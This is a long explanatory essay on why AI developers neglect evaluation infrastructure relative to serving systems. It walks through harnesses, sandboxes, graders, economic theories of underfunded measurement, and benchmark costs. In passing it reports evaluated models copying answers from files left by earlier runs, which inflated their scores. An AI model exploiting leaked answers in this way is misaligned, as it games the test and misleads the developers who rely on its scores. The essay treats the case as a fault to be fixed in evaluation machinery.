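# Why evaluation infrastructure tends to be neglected relative to inference infrastructure in AI organisations

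## What evaluation and inference infrastructure are, and what neglect would mean

Inference infrastructure, or serving infrastructure, is the hardware and software that run a trained large language model to answer users' requests. Evaluation infrastructure is everything a developer needs to test a model repeatedly and trust the results: the program that administers the tests, the isolated computers they run on, the means of grading, the logs, the analysis, and the people who maintain all this. Some tests measure what a model can do, such as fixing a bug in a program, and others measure how safely it behaves. Developers use the results to compare versions of a model and decide whether one is fit to release. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company's deployment and safety decisions depend on accurate measurement, and a flawed evaluation can mislead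 it about what its models can do.

The claim that AI organisations neglect evaluation infrastructure means that they give it less money, staff, time or authority than they should, while inference infrastructure fares better. No study has measured this directly across developers, so the evidence is indirect. What it proves depends on how the two systems work and which kind of neglect is meant.

### One request through a serving system

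When a user sends a question, a server splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A large service runs many copies of the model, so a router has to pick one. The paper *Simple is Better* (2026) describes how this is usually done. The router may first rule some copies out, then it scores the rest and sends the request to the best. A copy that has recently processed the same opening text can skip part of the work because it still has the intermediate results in memory.

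In vLLM, an open-source serving engine, the router scores each copy by multiplying its number of waiting requests by four and adding the number already running, then picks the copy with the lowest score (Gordic, *Inside vLLM*). For example, it picks a copy with two requests waiting and ten running, which scores 18, over one with four waiting and three running, which scores 19.

The request now joins a queue. The accelerators (usually GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic) work in steps, and a scheduler selects the requests for each step. A new request starts with "prefill", in which the model processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the reply. The next phase is "decode", in which the model adds roughly one token per step until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The server can stream each token to the user as it appears. When one reply ends, a waiting request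 can take its place at the next step, without waiting for the rest of the batch to finish. Engineers call this continuous batching, and it is now standard. Researchers even study how to order the queue. *Lightweight Scheduling Policies for Continuously Batched LLM Serving Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compares eight ways of doing so, across six models and three classes of GPU.

Batching matters because a GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory to produce even one token, and it can use the same read to produce tokens for other users. Gordic notes that, up to some batch size, computing ten tokens can take about as long as computing one. Past that size, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and every extra request slows all the others.

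Operators therefore watch throughput and latency. *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) lists two goals for serving systems, high throughput to reduce the cost of each request and low latency so that users wait less. Throughput is the number of requests or tokens that the system handles per second. Latency consists of the time until the first token arrives and the time between later tokens. Some operators also track "goodput", the throughput that meets their latency targets.

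Uptime is the share of time that a service works. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, published an uptime of 99.46% for the Claude API, the interface through which other programs call its models, over the 90 days to 26 August 2026. The shortfall is equivalent to just under twelve hours of complete outage.

Cost per token depends on throughput and the price of the hardware. In SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*, an Nvidia B300 GPU handles 1,779 tokens a second while each user receives 50 a second. That is 6.4 million tokens an hour, so at $2.26 per GPU-hour, a million tokens cost $0.35. Slower replies would reduce the cost further by raising throughput, which SemiAnalysis finds largely determines it. An operator can read all these figures off a running system, and bad ones soon lead to higher bills or complaints.

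### One task through an evaluation system

Testing a chatbot on single questions needs little infrastructure. The prompts, replies, labels and scores fit in a spreadsheet, as Lee (2026) points out in *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*. Testing an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools, needs much more.

Terminal-Bench, for example, is a benchmark of work at a computer's command line. According to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, each task is a folder that holds an instruction, a packaged software environment and a test script. An evaluation harness is the program that gives tasks to a model, runs them, grades the results and records the scores. It reads the folder and starts a sandbox, an isolated computer environment in which the agent works. The model is then connected to the sandbox by a scaffold, the code that lets it act as an agent by supplying tools, memory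 and a control loop. The scaffold sends the model the instruction, executes the command that comes back, returns the output, and repeats, sometimes hundreds of times.

When the agent stops or runs out of time, a grader decides whether the attempt succeeded. The grader can be a test script, another model or a person, and it has to check the right thing. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight, when the outcome that counts is whether the reservation exists in the database. The harness saves a log of every step, deletes the sandbox and adds the result to an aggregate score. A run is one attempt at one task, and a benchmark run is one pass through all the tasks.

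The word "harness" causes some confusion. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, and many engineers use "execution harness" for what others call the scaffold. The difference matters for scores because a scaffold is part of the agent being tested, while an evaluation harness is part of the system used to measure it.

Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks and a model would solve 30 of them if everything worked, so its correct score is 60%. The table covers each fault separately.

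| Where the fault lies | What happens | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|
| Task definition | Two instructions omit the file path that the tests check; the model solves both tasks but saves its work elsewhere | 28/50 = 56% |
| Sandbox | Three runs exceed a memory limit and die; one would have succeeded | 29/50 = 58% |
| Sandbox | Files from earlier runs remain, and the model copies four answers that it could not have found itself | 34/50 = 68% |
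| Scaffold | A limit on steps cuts off three runs that were going to succeed | 27/50 = 54% |
| Calls to the model | The serving system refuses some calls, and the scaffold submits five empty answers; three of those runs would have succeeded | 27/50 = 54% |
| Grader | The test script rejects two correct answers over rounding | 28/50 = 56% |
| Log | Nothing records why runs failed | 30/50 = 60%, but nobody can check it |
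| Aggregate score | The script drops six failed runs as "incomplete" | 30/44 = 68% |

The numbers are invented, but most of the faults have real counterparts. Anthropic reports a Terminal-Bench task with an unstated file path, a model that read the history of earlier runs, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes runs that hit a provider's rate limit, failed silently and were scored as wrong answers. An infrastructure error is a failure caused by the test machinery rather than the model. Not every such error loses a point. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, most of the runs that crashed under strict memory limits would have failed anyway, which is why the memory fault in the table removes one success and not three.

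Nobody could spot most of these faults from the score. If the 50 tasks are a sample of some wider class of work, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and most of the errors in the table are smaller than that. Repeating the benchmark averages out random variation between runs, but it doesn't correct for a missing file path. Faults can also cancel out. The missing paths and the rounding problem together remove four successes and the leftover files add four, so the harness still reports 60%. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, say that developers usually see a composite score move by a few points without knowing why. Finding the cause takes decent logs and someone with time to read them.

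### Shared accelerators, shared faults

Each time the scaffold calls the model, it sends a request to a serving system, which queues and batches it like any other. Evaluations therefore compete for accelerators with customer traffic, training, or both, and problems in serving affect them too.

Outside evaluators are most affected by this, since they usually reach a model through the same interface as paying customers. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 agent runs and quickly hit rate limits at every provider once they ran tasks in parallel. Anthropic's default spending limit, even at its highest tier, was $5,000 a month. One provider, Together AI, switched the model behind its DeepSeek R1 address to a newer version without changing the name, so results from before and after the switch were no longer comparable. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because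 its interface responds more slowly under heavy traffic, though it has not measured the effect. A developer can protect its own tests by reserving hardware for them, which an outside evaluator can't easily do.

A sensible decision about serving can do similar damage. An operator who puts more requests into each batch cuts the cost per token and slows each reply. Someone chatting may barely notice, but an agent with thirty minutes to finish a task gets through fewer steps and may fail where it would have succeeded on a less busy server, even though the model is the same.

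The best record of how evaluation competes for GPUs inside a developer is a trace from Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers six months of 2023 on two clusters with 4,704 GPUs in total. The laboratory reserved most of the GPUs for pretraining, the long initial phase of training, and ran evaluations at lower priority on the rest. Evaluation jobs waited longest, even though they were small and short. They also used their GPUs inefficiently. A job on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, spent 29.5% of its time loading the model and preparing data and 19.0% testing the programs the model had written, so the GPU sat idle for about half the job. The laboratory's engineers separated those stages from the GPU work and finished sets of evaluations up to 1.8 times as fast. The trace is three years old, comes from one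 laboratory, and covers only competition with training, because customers' requests ran on a separate cluster.

### Four things that neglect can mean

On one of the two Shanghai clusters, evaluations made up 92.9% of the jobs and used 0.8% of the GPU time, while pretraining used 94.0%. Training a large model takes far more arithmetic than testing it, so this difference isn't evidence of neglect. Serving twice the customer traffic also takes roughly twice the accelerators, but it doesn't require twice the tests. The computation evaluation needs depends on how many versions of a model are tested, on how many tasks, and how many times. The long queues for evaluation also had a reason, because a stalled pretraining job can leave hundreds of GPUs idle. The idle time within evaluation jobs is better evidence of neglect, since the laboratory was able to remove much of it by reorganising the software.

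A better test of neglect is whether more evaluation would have been worth its cost. Suppose running a safety benchmark five more times costs $20,000 and has a one in fifty chance of exposing a fault that would otherwise cost the company $5 million after release. The extra runs are worth $100,000 on average, so a company that skips them is neglecting evaluation. If the chance is one in a thousand, they are worth only $5,000, and skipping them is reasonable however large the serving budget. The answer also depends on whether the calculation includes users' losses, which may be large even when the company's are small.

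Neglect in this sense can take four forms, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The most obvious form of neglect is too little money or compute. Budgets and accelerator hours would be some evidence of it, but a list of tests that a developer wanted to run and lacked the resources to run would be better evidence. Kapoor and colleagues had to rely on single runs for most of their results because repetition cost too much. However, theirs was a research project with a compute bill of about $40,000, so its limited budget is weak evidence of what a large developer can afford.

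A developer can also have plenty of accelerators but too few engineers, or no team that owns the system. A team owns a system if it is named as responsible for keeping it working and has the authority and time to do so. Evidence of these problems would be found in staffing lists, on-call rotas and the time taken to repair reported faults. Anthropic tried several arrangements and found that dedicated teams worked best for the core infrastructure, while subject experts and product teams wrote most of the tasks. This is one company's account of itself, but it suggests that clear ownership takes deliberate effort to establish.

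Poor maintenance is the easiest form of neglect to document from outside because it leaves traces in the code. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and they note that test environments drift as outside software changes. Lee uses the term "evaluation debt" for the everyday version: tasks in one file, grading prompts in a shared spreadsheet, screenshots of failures pasted into a chat channel, and a dashboard with a green line that nobody can trace to the run that produced it. A count of defects shows that a test has problems but not why, since a well-funded team can write bad tests too. Terminal-Bench is also a public benchmark, not a developer's private harness.

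Finally, evaluators may have too little time or authority before a release. A developer could have an excellent, well-staffed evaluation harness and still give testers the final model only two days before a fixed launch date. Some regressions (changes that make a system worse at something it did well before) would then reach users because the tests had not finished, or because the testers found them but could not stop the launch. Budgets and defect counts do not show these problems. Identifying them requires the dates when testers received the model and when the company released it, and some record of what happened after bad results.

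## Economic and organisational theories of why measurement is underfunded

Long before large language models existed, economists and management researchers studying schoolteachers, building contractors and chemical plants explained why organisations neglect some kinds of necessary work. Their theories can therefore show how an AI developer might come to neglect evaluation, but not whether any developer has. Each theory can also be tested against evidence.

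### One engineer, two tasks

Suppose a company asks one engineer both to speed up its serving system and to maintain its evaluation harness. Faster serving shows up on a dashboard within hours, but a better harness mostly leads to fewer wrong conclusions, which are hard to count. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied jobs of this kind in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, and their leading example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Critics of such pay feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests miss, to concentrate on the basic skills being tested.

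In the model, an employer sets the rewards and a worker decides how much effort to put into each task. Let t1 be the engineer's effort on serving and t2 the effort on evaluation. The rewards a1 and a2 are what the engineer gains from one more unit of effort on each, and here they can include promotion and praise as well as pay. Effort also has a personal cost. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow many cost functions, and a simple one is

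cost = ½(t1² + t2²) + k·t1·t2

The number k, assumed for now to be between 0 and 1, measures how much the tasks compete for attention. A long day on serving makes it harder to work on evaluation if k is positive, but not if k is zero.

The engineer chooses the efforts that maximise a1·t1 + a2·t2 minus the cost. At that point, one more unit of effort on either task brings in exactly what it costs. Differentiating the cost with respect to t1 and then t2 gives

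a1 = t1 + k·t2

a2 = t2 + k·t1

and solving this pair of equations for the efforts gives

t1 = (a1 − k·a2) / (1 − k²)

t2 = (a2 − k·a1) / (1 − k²)

So the engineer does evaluation work (t2 > 0) only if a2 is greater than k·a1. Otherwise the engineer does none, even if the company offers some reward for it.

If k = 0.5, the reward for serving is a1 = 1 and the reward for evaluation is a2 = 0.6, the engineer puts 0.93 units of effort into serving and 0.13 into evaluation. Evaluation earns 60% as much reward as serving but gets a seventh as much effort. If the company raises a1 to 1.2 and leaves a2 unchanged, evaluation effort drops to zero. If it cuts a1 to 0.8, evaluation effort doubles to 0.27. A company can therefore damage evaluation by paying more for other work, even if it leaves the evaluation budget unchanged.

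People also do some work because they enjoy it or think it matters. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers would teach some higher-order skills without a bonus, and that workers in general like working up to a point and need incentives only to go beyond it. An engineer who gets 0.6 units of satisfaction from evaluation work, and no other reward for it, behaves exactly like the one in the example. This matters in AI safety, where many people care about the result. A large enough bonus for serving can therefore stop evaluation work that people would otherwise have done without a bonus.

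a2 is usually expected to be low because evaluation work is hard to measure. A reward tied to a noisy measure makes the engineer's income depend partly on luck, so the employer has to pay extra for the risk, and the best reward shrinks as the noise grows. But an employer who understands that rewarding serving draws effort away from evaluation will also reduce a1. Suppose a unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the company, k is 0.5, and serving can be measured perfectly but evaluation can't be measured at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula then gives a best a1 of 0.5, half of what the serving work is worth. They also show that a fixed wage with no bonus can be best when the unmeasured task is essential.

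A sensible employer in this model would therefore weaken the rewards for serving and protect evaluation. Neglect follows only if employers misjudge the trade-off or can't weaken those rewards. The second seems quite likely for a company with paying customers, because an engineer who fixes an outage gets thanked regardless of the bonus scheme.

Employers can also separate the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the best arrangement gives the hard-to-measure tasks to one worker and the easy-to-measure tasks to another, with stronger incentives for the second. Anthropic's preference for dedicated teams to run the core of its evaluation infrastructure fits this result. A separate team doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a manager still has to divide headcount between the two teams, and that manager's own work also includes both kinds of task.

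Experiments partly support the theory. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, paid bonuses for quantity in Chinese factories and hired inspectors to check quality without the workers' knowledge. Workers gave up some quality to produce more, but the effect was statistically significant only among those on flat-rate base pay. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, found conditions in which paying per piece raised both quantity and quality, because workers took the offer as a sign that the employer was good at monitoring them. An engineer who expects managers to notice a broken evaluation harness might react the same way.

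Work on one task may also make the other easier. Tools that engineers build to trace slow requests can make evaluation logs easier to produce, which would make k negative. With k = −0.5, a reward of 1 for serving and nothing for evaluation still produces 0.67 units of evaluation effort. There would be good evidence against the multitask explanation if developers with the strongest rewards for serving had the best-maintained evaluation harnesses, or if promotion records showed evaluation engineers doing as well as serving engineers while evaluation systems still decayed.

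### What makes an evaluation popular

Wei, who built two benchmarks that several large developers have used, argues in *Successful language model evals* that the field should invest more in evaluations even though the work is painful and "usually not rewarded as much as modeling work". This suggests that a2 was low, but it is one person's impression from the GPT-4 era, and it compares evaluation with building models rather than serving them.

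He counts an evaluation as successful if breakthrough papers use it and researchers trust it. He thinks most fail because of one of seven mistakes: they have too few examples (he recommends at least 1,000), contain wrong answers, produce too many separate scores, take too much work to run, test something nobody cares about, grade incorrectly, or soon become too easy. He liked BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, but it spread less than it deserved because it included two types of test that needed different infrastructure, which made it inconvenient to run.

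Avoiding these mistakes takes a lot of work, and the builder's work continues after publication. Wei usually offers to run his benchmarks on other people's models, since researchers whose model does well will promote the benchmark. He also advises getting managers to value an evaluation, because they can ask their staff to run it. In the model's terms, this is a way to raise a2.

Wei observes that successful evaluations tend to have a big paper that claims a victory on them. This gives researchers a reason to build tests on which the next model will look good. A safety test that delays a launch offers no such victory, so its builder has to get credit some other way. Wei's list would also favour some poor instruments. He can't think of a great evaluation without a single-number metric, but such a metric can improve while serious failures become more common. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang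 and Esposito (2026) studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews. After an update in April 2026, its overall quality index rose by 0.20 standard deviations, which would have looked like an improvement to a manager who watched only the index, but its rate of critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. They had only two batches of scores on each side of the update and don't claim that it caused either change.

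Evaluations can be very influential and still be neglected. Wei thinks a key job of a team lead is to choose which evaluation the team should optimise, which suggests that leaders pay attention to scores. But a lab can care a great deal about its results on a benchmark while nobody gets much credit for maintaining it.

### The capability trap

The multitask model describes one decision at one moment, while *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes how neglect builds up over time. Repenning and Sterman had spent a decade on more than a dozen case studies of companies that tried to improve how they worked, in industries from semiconductors to oil. The paper's title quotes an engineer at a car company.

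In their account, output depends on the hours people spend working and on the capability of the process they use. Capability behaves like a stock. Maintenance, training and improvement add to it after a delay, and it erodes without them, as machines wear out and procedures become obsolete. When output falls short of a target, managers can press people to work harder or invest in a better process. They usually apply pressure because it works sooner. Once people have no spare hours left, they meet the target by skipping maintenance.

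Cutting maintenance raises output at first, because the time saved goes into production and capability has not yet fallen. Repenning and Sterman call this interval a "grace period". Capability later declines, output drops below its starting level, and the larger shortfall brings more pressure and even less maintenance. They call this cycle the capability trap.

The grace period can be misleading, as an invented example shows. A product team works 100 hours a week, 80 on new features and 20 on its evaluation harness, and produces 80 units of useful work. When it stops maintaining the harness, its weekly output jumps to 100 units, then falls by 3% each week because of faults the harness would have caught. Output stays above the old rate for eight weeks and is down to 69 units by the end of the 13-week quarter. The quarter's total is still about 1,090 units, against 1,040 had the team kept up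 the maintenance, so a manager who looks at the total will conclude that the cut worked.

Managers can also misread why output rose. Repenning and Sterman imagine a manager who puts pressure on workers and gets the equivalent of six extra hours a week from each. Two of those hours come from shorter breaks and four from skipped maintenance and training. Because the manager can't see the difference, he credits all six to harder work and overestimates the benefit of pressure by a factor of three. When performance falls months later, he is likely to conclude that people have become lazy again. Over the years, companies promote those who rescue projects in a crisis, and these people tend to favour others like themselves.

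The best evidence comes from the chemicals company Du Pont. In 1991 it was spending 10–30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. Plants that adopted a programme of planned maintenance by the end of 1993 cut their direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. Du Pont doesn't seem to have assigned plants to the programme at random, so plants with keener staff may have joined first. At a BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, a similar programme raised maintenance costs by 30% in its first six months. The average time between pump failures later rose from 12 months to 58. Managers there had played a simulation beforehand and expected the early rise in costs. Without that preparation, they might well have cancelled the programme.

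Evaluation harnesses, like pumps, need upkeep. A broken pump stops production, but a decayed harness can keep producing plausible scores. Because the harness is also the tool that would reveal the loss, the grace period could last until users complain. In this respect, the trap may be worse for evaluation than for the machinery that Repenning and Sterman studied.

It is harder to say what would refute the theory, because anyone can explain an absence of losses by saying that the grace period hasn't ended. A fair test therefore has to fix the expected delay in advance. The theory would look wrong for AI if developers that cut evaluation work saw no increase in regressions reaching users over, say, the following year, or if developers with plenty of spare staff and no launch pressure neglected their evaluation harnesses just as much. Promotions for engineers who catch faults before release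 would also count against it. The original evidence is also narrow. Repenning and Sterman develop the theory in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* from one firm's attempts to improve two of its processes, so the theory will naturally fit that case.

### What an evaluation is worth, and to whom

The explanations so far treat the neglect as a mistake, at least from the company's point of view, but it can also follow from a correct calculation. In decision theory, the value of information is the benefit of learning something uncertain before making a choice. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that analysts usually measure it as an expected sum of money when the decision-maker is risk-neutral.

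Consider a developer that plans to release a model and will delay the release if an evaluation raises an alarm. The evaluation is worth

p·d·(L − D) − (1 − p)·f·D − c

where

- p is the probability that the model has a serious fault
- d is the probability that the evaluation detects the fault if it exists
- f is the probability of a false alarm if it doesn't
- L is the developer's loss if it releases a faulty model
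- D is the cost of delaying the release to investigate and repair
- c is the cost of the evaluation.

The first term is the gain from catching a real fault, when the developer incurs D but avoids L. The second is the cost of needlessly delaying a sound model. The formula assumes that a delay always removes the fault.

Suppose p = 0.02, d = 0.6, f = 0.1, D = $5 million and c = 0. If a faulty release causes $100 million of damage and the developer bears all of it, the evaluation is worth 0.02 × 0.6 × $95 million minus 0.98 × 0.1 × $5 million, or $0.65 million. If the developer bears only 40% of the damage and other people bear the rest, L is $40 million and the evaluation's value to the developer falls to −$0.07 million. The developer is then better off without the test, even though it is free and society would gain from it.

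With these numbers, a selfish developer would ignore the free test's result, making the test worth zero to that developer. In 1,000 releases there would be 12 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so an alarm means an 11% chance of a real fault. Releasing anyway costs the developer an average of about $4.4 million (11% of $40 million), less than the $5 million cost of a delay.

False alarms cause most of the harm, and their frequency depends on the infrastructure. The table shows what happens if better sandboxes and graders reduce f from 10% to 2% while the other numbers stay fixed.

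| False-alarm rate | Developer bears all $100m | Developer bears $40m |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.65m | −$0.07m |
| 2% | $1.04m | $0.32m |

Better infrastructure makes the test worth running even for the developer that bears 40% of the damage. But a developer with a noisy harness may correctly judge that its evaluations are worth little, decline to fund them, and so keep the harness noisy. To break this cycle, it would have to estimate the value of a harness it doesn't have.

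Economists call a loss that falls on others an externality. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention the example of homeowners with fire insurance, who have too little reason to prevent fires. The same thing can happen between teams in one company. According to *Asymmetric Eval Economics*, a practitioner's post on tianpan.co, whoever builds a good test set bears the cost while every later model change benefits, so the work ends up "funded by no one in particular". The post puts the cost at about $5,000 to build and $5,000 a year to maintain, against more than $50,000 a year in avoided rework, but gives no source for these figures. If they are roughly right, a team that receives only a tenth of the benefit would have almost no reason to pay.

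If externalities are the main reason measurement is underfunded, we would expect developers to neglect tests for harm to outsiders more than tests for faults that drive away paying customers. If they neglect both equally, or if their spending on safety tests stays the same when their legal liability increases, that would suggest another cause.

### The case for spending little

Low spending on evaluation is sometimes reasonable. If the developer bears the whole $100 million loss but only one model in 500 has the fault, the evaluation in the example is worth −$0.39 million, because false alarms outnumber real ones by more than 80 to one. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) shows that a doctor should test a patient only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the lower one the doctor should withhold treatment, and above the upper one the doctor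 should treat. With the illustrative numbers and the full $100 million loss, the thresholds for a fault are about 0.9% and 10.6%. A developer that thinks the probability of a fault is above the upper threshold should repair the model without evaluating it first.

Zhang and Esposito make the objection more general. They prove that an evaluation, however many tests it includes, has no value if its findings can't affect which repairs the company makes, and conclude that nobody can judge an evaluation budget separately from a repair budget. In one of their examples, an agent has two possible faults, exactly one of which is real and will cost 10 units unless repaired, and each repair costs 1. A company that can't make any repairs gains nothing from learning which fault is real. A company that can make one repair gains 5. A company that can make two gains only 1, because it could otherwise make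 both repairs and the knowledge just saves it the unneeded one.

Their case study suggests that this problem occurs in practice. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of the interviewing agent between March and August 2026, in roughly fortnightly batches, but the company changed the version in use only three times in that period and cited no evaluation findings in its change log. Zhang and Esposito infer that repairs were scarcer than information, but note that a policy of bundling changes into a few updates would produce the same pattern. Scoring more often would probably have achieved little.

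Even so, the scoring didn't have to achieve much to be worthwhile. Reviewers' pay came to $7,806 a month. By September the company was receiving 428 fewer support tickets a month about interviews than its earlier pattern implied. If each ticket costs $100 to handle, the scoring had to cause 18% of that fall to cover reviewers' pay. At $25 a ticket, it had to cause 73%. Nobody knows how much of the fall it caused, because the company evaluated every part of the service and had nothing to compare against. The calculation also leaves out the time engineers spent acting on the findings.

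People who run evaluations professionally also worry about having too many. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Netflix, argues that every evaluation should have a clear role in decisions, because each new one makes the results as a whole harder to interpret. The contributors disagreed about how to keep the number under control. Some wanted better infrastructure to run, maintain and inspect many evaluations, while others wanted to measure how each metric relates to long-term goals such as revenue and user retention. The second approach would be risky for safety tests, since harm to people who aren't customers may never affect revenue.

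Another complaint, made in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026), is that current evaluations focus on what models can do and give managers little evidence about what happens when people use them. A manager who spends little on such tests may therefore have judged them correctly. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) accepts much of the criticism of safety benchmarks but rejects the conclusion that they are close to worthless. It proposes working out in advance which claims a given test could support.

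The argument that evaluations are underfunded because they are useless is partly right, but it can confuse cause and effect. An evaluation may change no decision because its scores are too noisy to act on, or because the people who run it can't delay a launch, and both are forms of neglect. The argument is also hard to apply to the largest developers, since OpenAI states that its deployment and safety decisions depend on accurate measurement. One way to check whether low spending is neglect is to look at what the developer committed to beforehand. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that evaluation reports name the decisions that the results inform and the outcomes that would trigger action, such as cancelling a release. A developer that has named such an outcome has little excuse for maintaining the test badly. If no result would stop a release, spending little on the test makes sense,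 and the problem is the evaluators' lack of authority.

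## What running evaluations costs in money and time

The worked examples of what an evaluation is worth set its cost, c, at zero. In practice, running an agent benchmark once can cost from a few cents to about $10,000, excluding repeat runs and engineers' pay. Whether that is a lot depends on the organisation, so price explains neglect much better in some than in others.

### The price of one pass

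*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) collects the prices of running more than a dozen benchmarks. The table gives six of these prices, each for one agent attempting every task once.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answers research questions by searching the web | $7.80–$2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 faults in real software | $4–$1,600 |
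| Online Mind2Web | Carries out 300 tasks on websites | $5–$1,610 |
| PaperBench Code-Dev | Writes the code for 20 research papers, without running it | about $4,200 |
| MLE-bench | Enters 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicates 20 research papers in full | about $9,500 |

The ranges are wide because the cost depends on the model, the scaffold and how many tokens the agent may use. Among the models Kapoor and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. On Online Mind2Web, they paid $1,577 to test Claude Sonnet 4 with one scaffold and $171 to test GPT-5 with another, and the cheaper agent scored two points higher. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do still have to pay to test several scaffolds, including those that perform badly.

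Grading can also be expensive. In PaperBench, OpenAI's o1 model costs about $400 to attempt one paper, or $8,000 for 20 papers. A small model grades each attempt against a long list of criteria for $66, which adds $1,320. Grading with o1 would cost about $830 a paper, or $16,600 in total, about twice as much as the attempts. OpenAI built the Code-Dev version because many groups could not afford the full one. It costs less than half as much, but it doesn't test whether the code works.

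Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an average of $1.84 for each of its 21,730 runs. Some combinations of model and benchmark are very expensive, however. They estimated that testing Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web would cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else together, and left it out.

Reproducing a given evaluation result quickly becomes cheaper as model prices fall. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any other transformative technology in history. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. At the slowest of these rates, a $9,500 PaperBench result would cost about $1,100 a year later.

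But that is the price of reproducing last year's result. Evaluators mostly need to test the newest models, and reasoning models do better when more is spent on running them, so finding their limits means paying for long attempts. Cottier therefore expects thorough and timely evaluation to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. This is a rough figure from a short talk, but his argument doesn't depend on it. An ability that is expensive to demonstrate today will soon be cheap enough for many people to use, so an organisation that skips the expensive test loses its chance to prepare.

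### Why agent benchmarks are hard to shorten

One way to save money is to use fewer tasks, which works very well for static benchmarks, where a model answers a fixed list of questions without tools. In 2022, Stanford researchers spent the equivalent of roughly $100,000 on HELM, which tested 30 models in 42 scenarios. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Perlitz and colleagues later found that a hundredth or even a two-hundredth of the computation would have been enough to rank the models in nearly the same order. Another team cut MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

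Such large cuts are possible because most of the questions are redundant. If a model's answers to some questions predict its answers to the rest, an evaluator needs to ask only the first group. Item response theory, which the designers of school and university exams also use, gives a way to choose them. In a common version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

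where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The information that one answer provides about θ is a²P(1 − P), which is largest when P is one half. A question that the model has a 95% chance of answering correctly provides about a fifth as much. A hundred well-chosen questions can therefore replace thousands that nearly every model gets right or nearly every model gets wrong.

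*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) applies a similar idea to eight agent benchmarks, keeping only the tasks with past pass rates between 30% and 70%. A task that every agent passes, or every agent fails, can be dropped without affecting the ranking. This rule preserved rankings better than random selection or a greedy search for the best subset, and it kept working when the scaffolds changed or newer agents arrived. It reduced the number of tasks by a factor of only 2 to 3.5.

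Agent benchmarks are harder to cut down than multiple-choice ones, partly because they are small to begin with. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so a hundredfold cut would leave less than one. Agents' results are also more random, because a long attempt can go wrong at any step. This means that a task's pass rate alone doesn't show whether the task helps to rank agents. If the rate is 50%, the better half of the agents may always solve the task, or every agent may solve it half the time, in which case it doesn't help to rank them. A new scaffold can also change which tasks are hard, so a subset that suits one scaffold may mislead with another.

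Ghosh and colleagues know of no general way to shorten benchmarks in which training a model is part of the test. To evaluate one new design on The Well, a collection of 16 physics and biology datasets, researchers train it 80 times, for 12 hours each time.

These methods also pose a problem for safety decisions, because they aim to preserve rankings. A developer about to release a model needs to know whether it can do something dangerous that no earlier model could, and may not care whether it ranks third or fourth. Past pass rates on a task that tests for such an ability are close to zero, so a filter like Ndzomga's would remove the task. A shortened benchmark is useful for comparing versions during development, but a developer still needs the full set before a release.

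### What repetition costs

Most of these prices cover a single run of each task, but an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. The cost of measuring a model precisely follows from simple statistics.

Suppose a benchmark has a fixed set of n tasks and the model attempts each one k times. Let pᵢ be the probability that it solves task i. One run scores 1 or 0, and its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The variance is zero if the model always succeeds or always fails, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 if the model succeeds half the time. Call the average of these variances over all the tasks s². Averaging k independent runs divides each task's variance by k, and the benchmark score is the average of n such results, so the variance of the score is

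(1/n²) × [sum over tasks of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/k] = s²/(nk)

The standard error is the square root of this, √(s²/(nk)).

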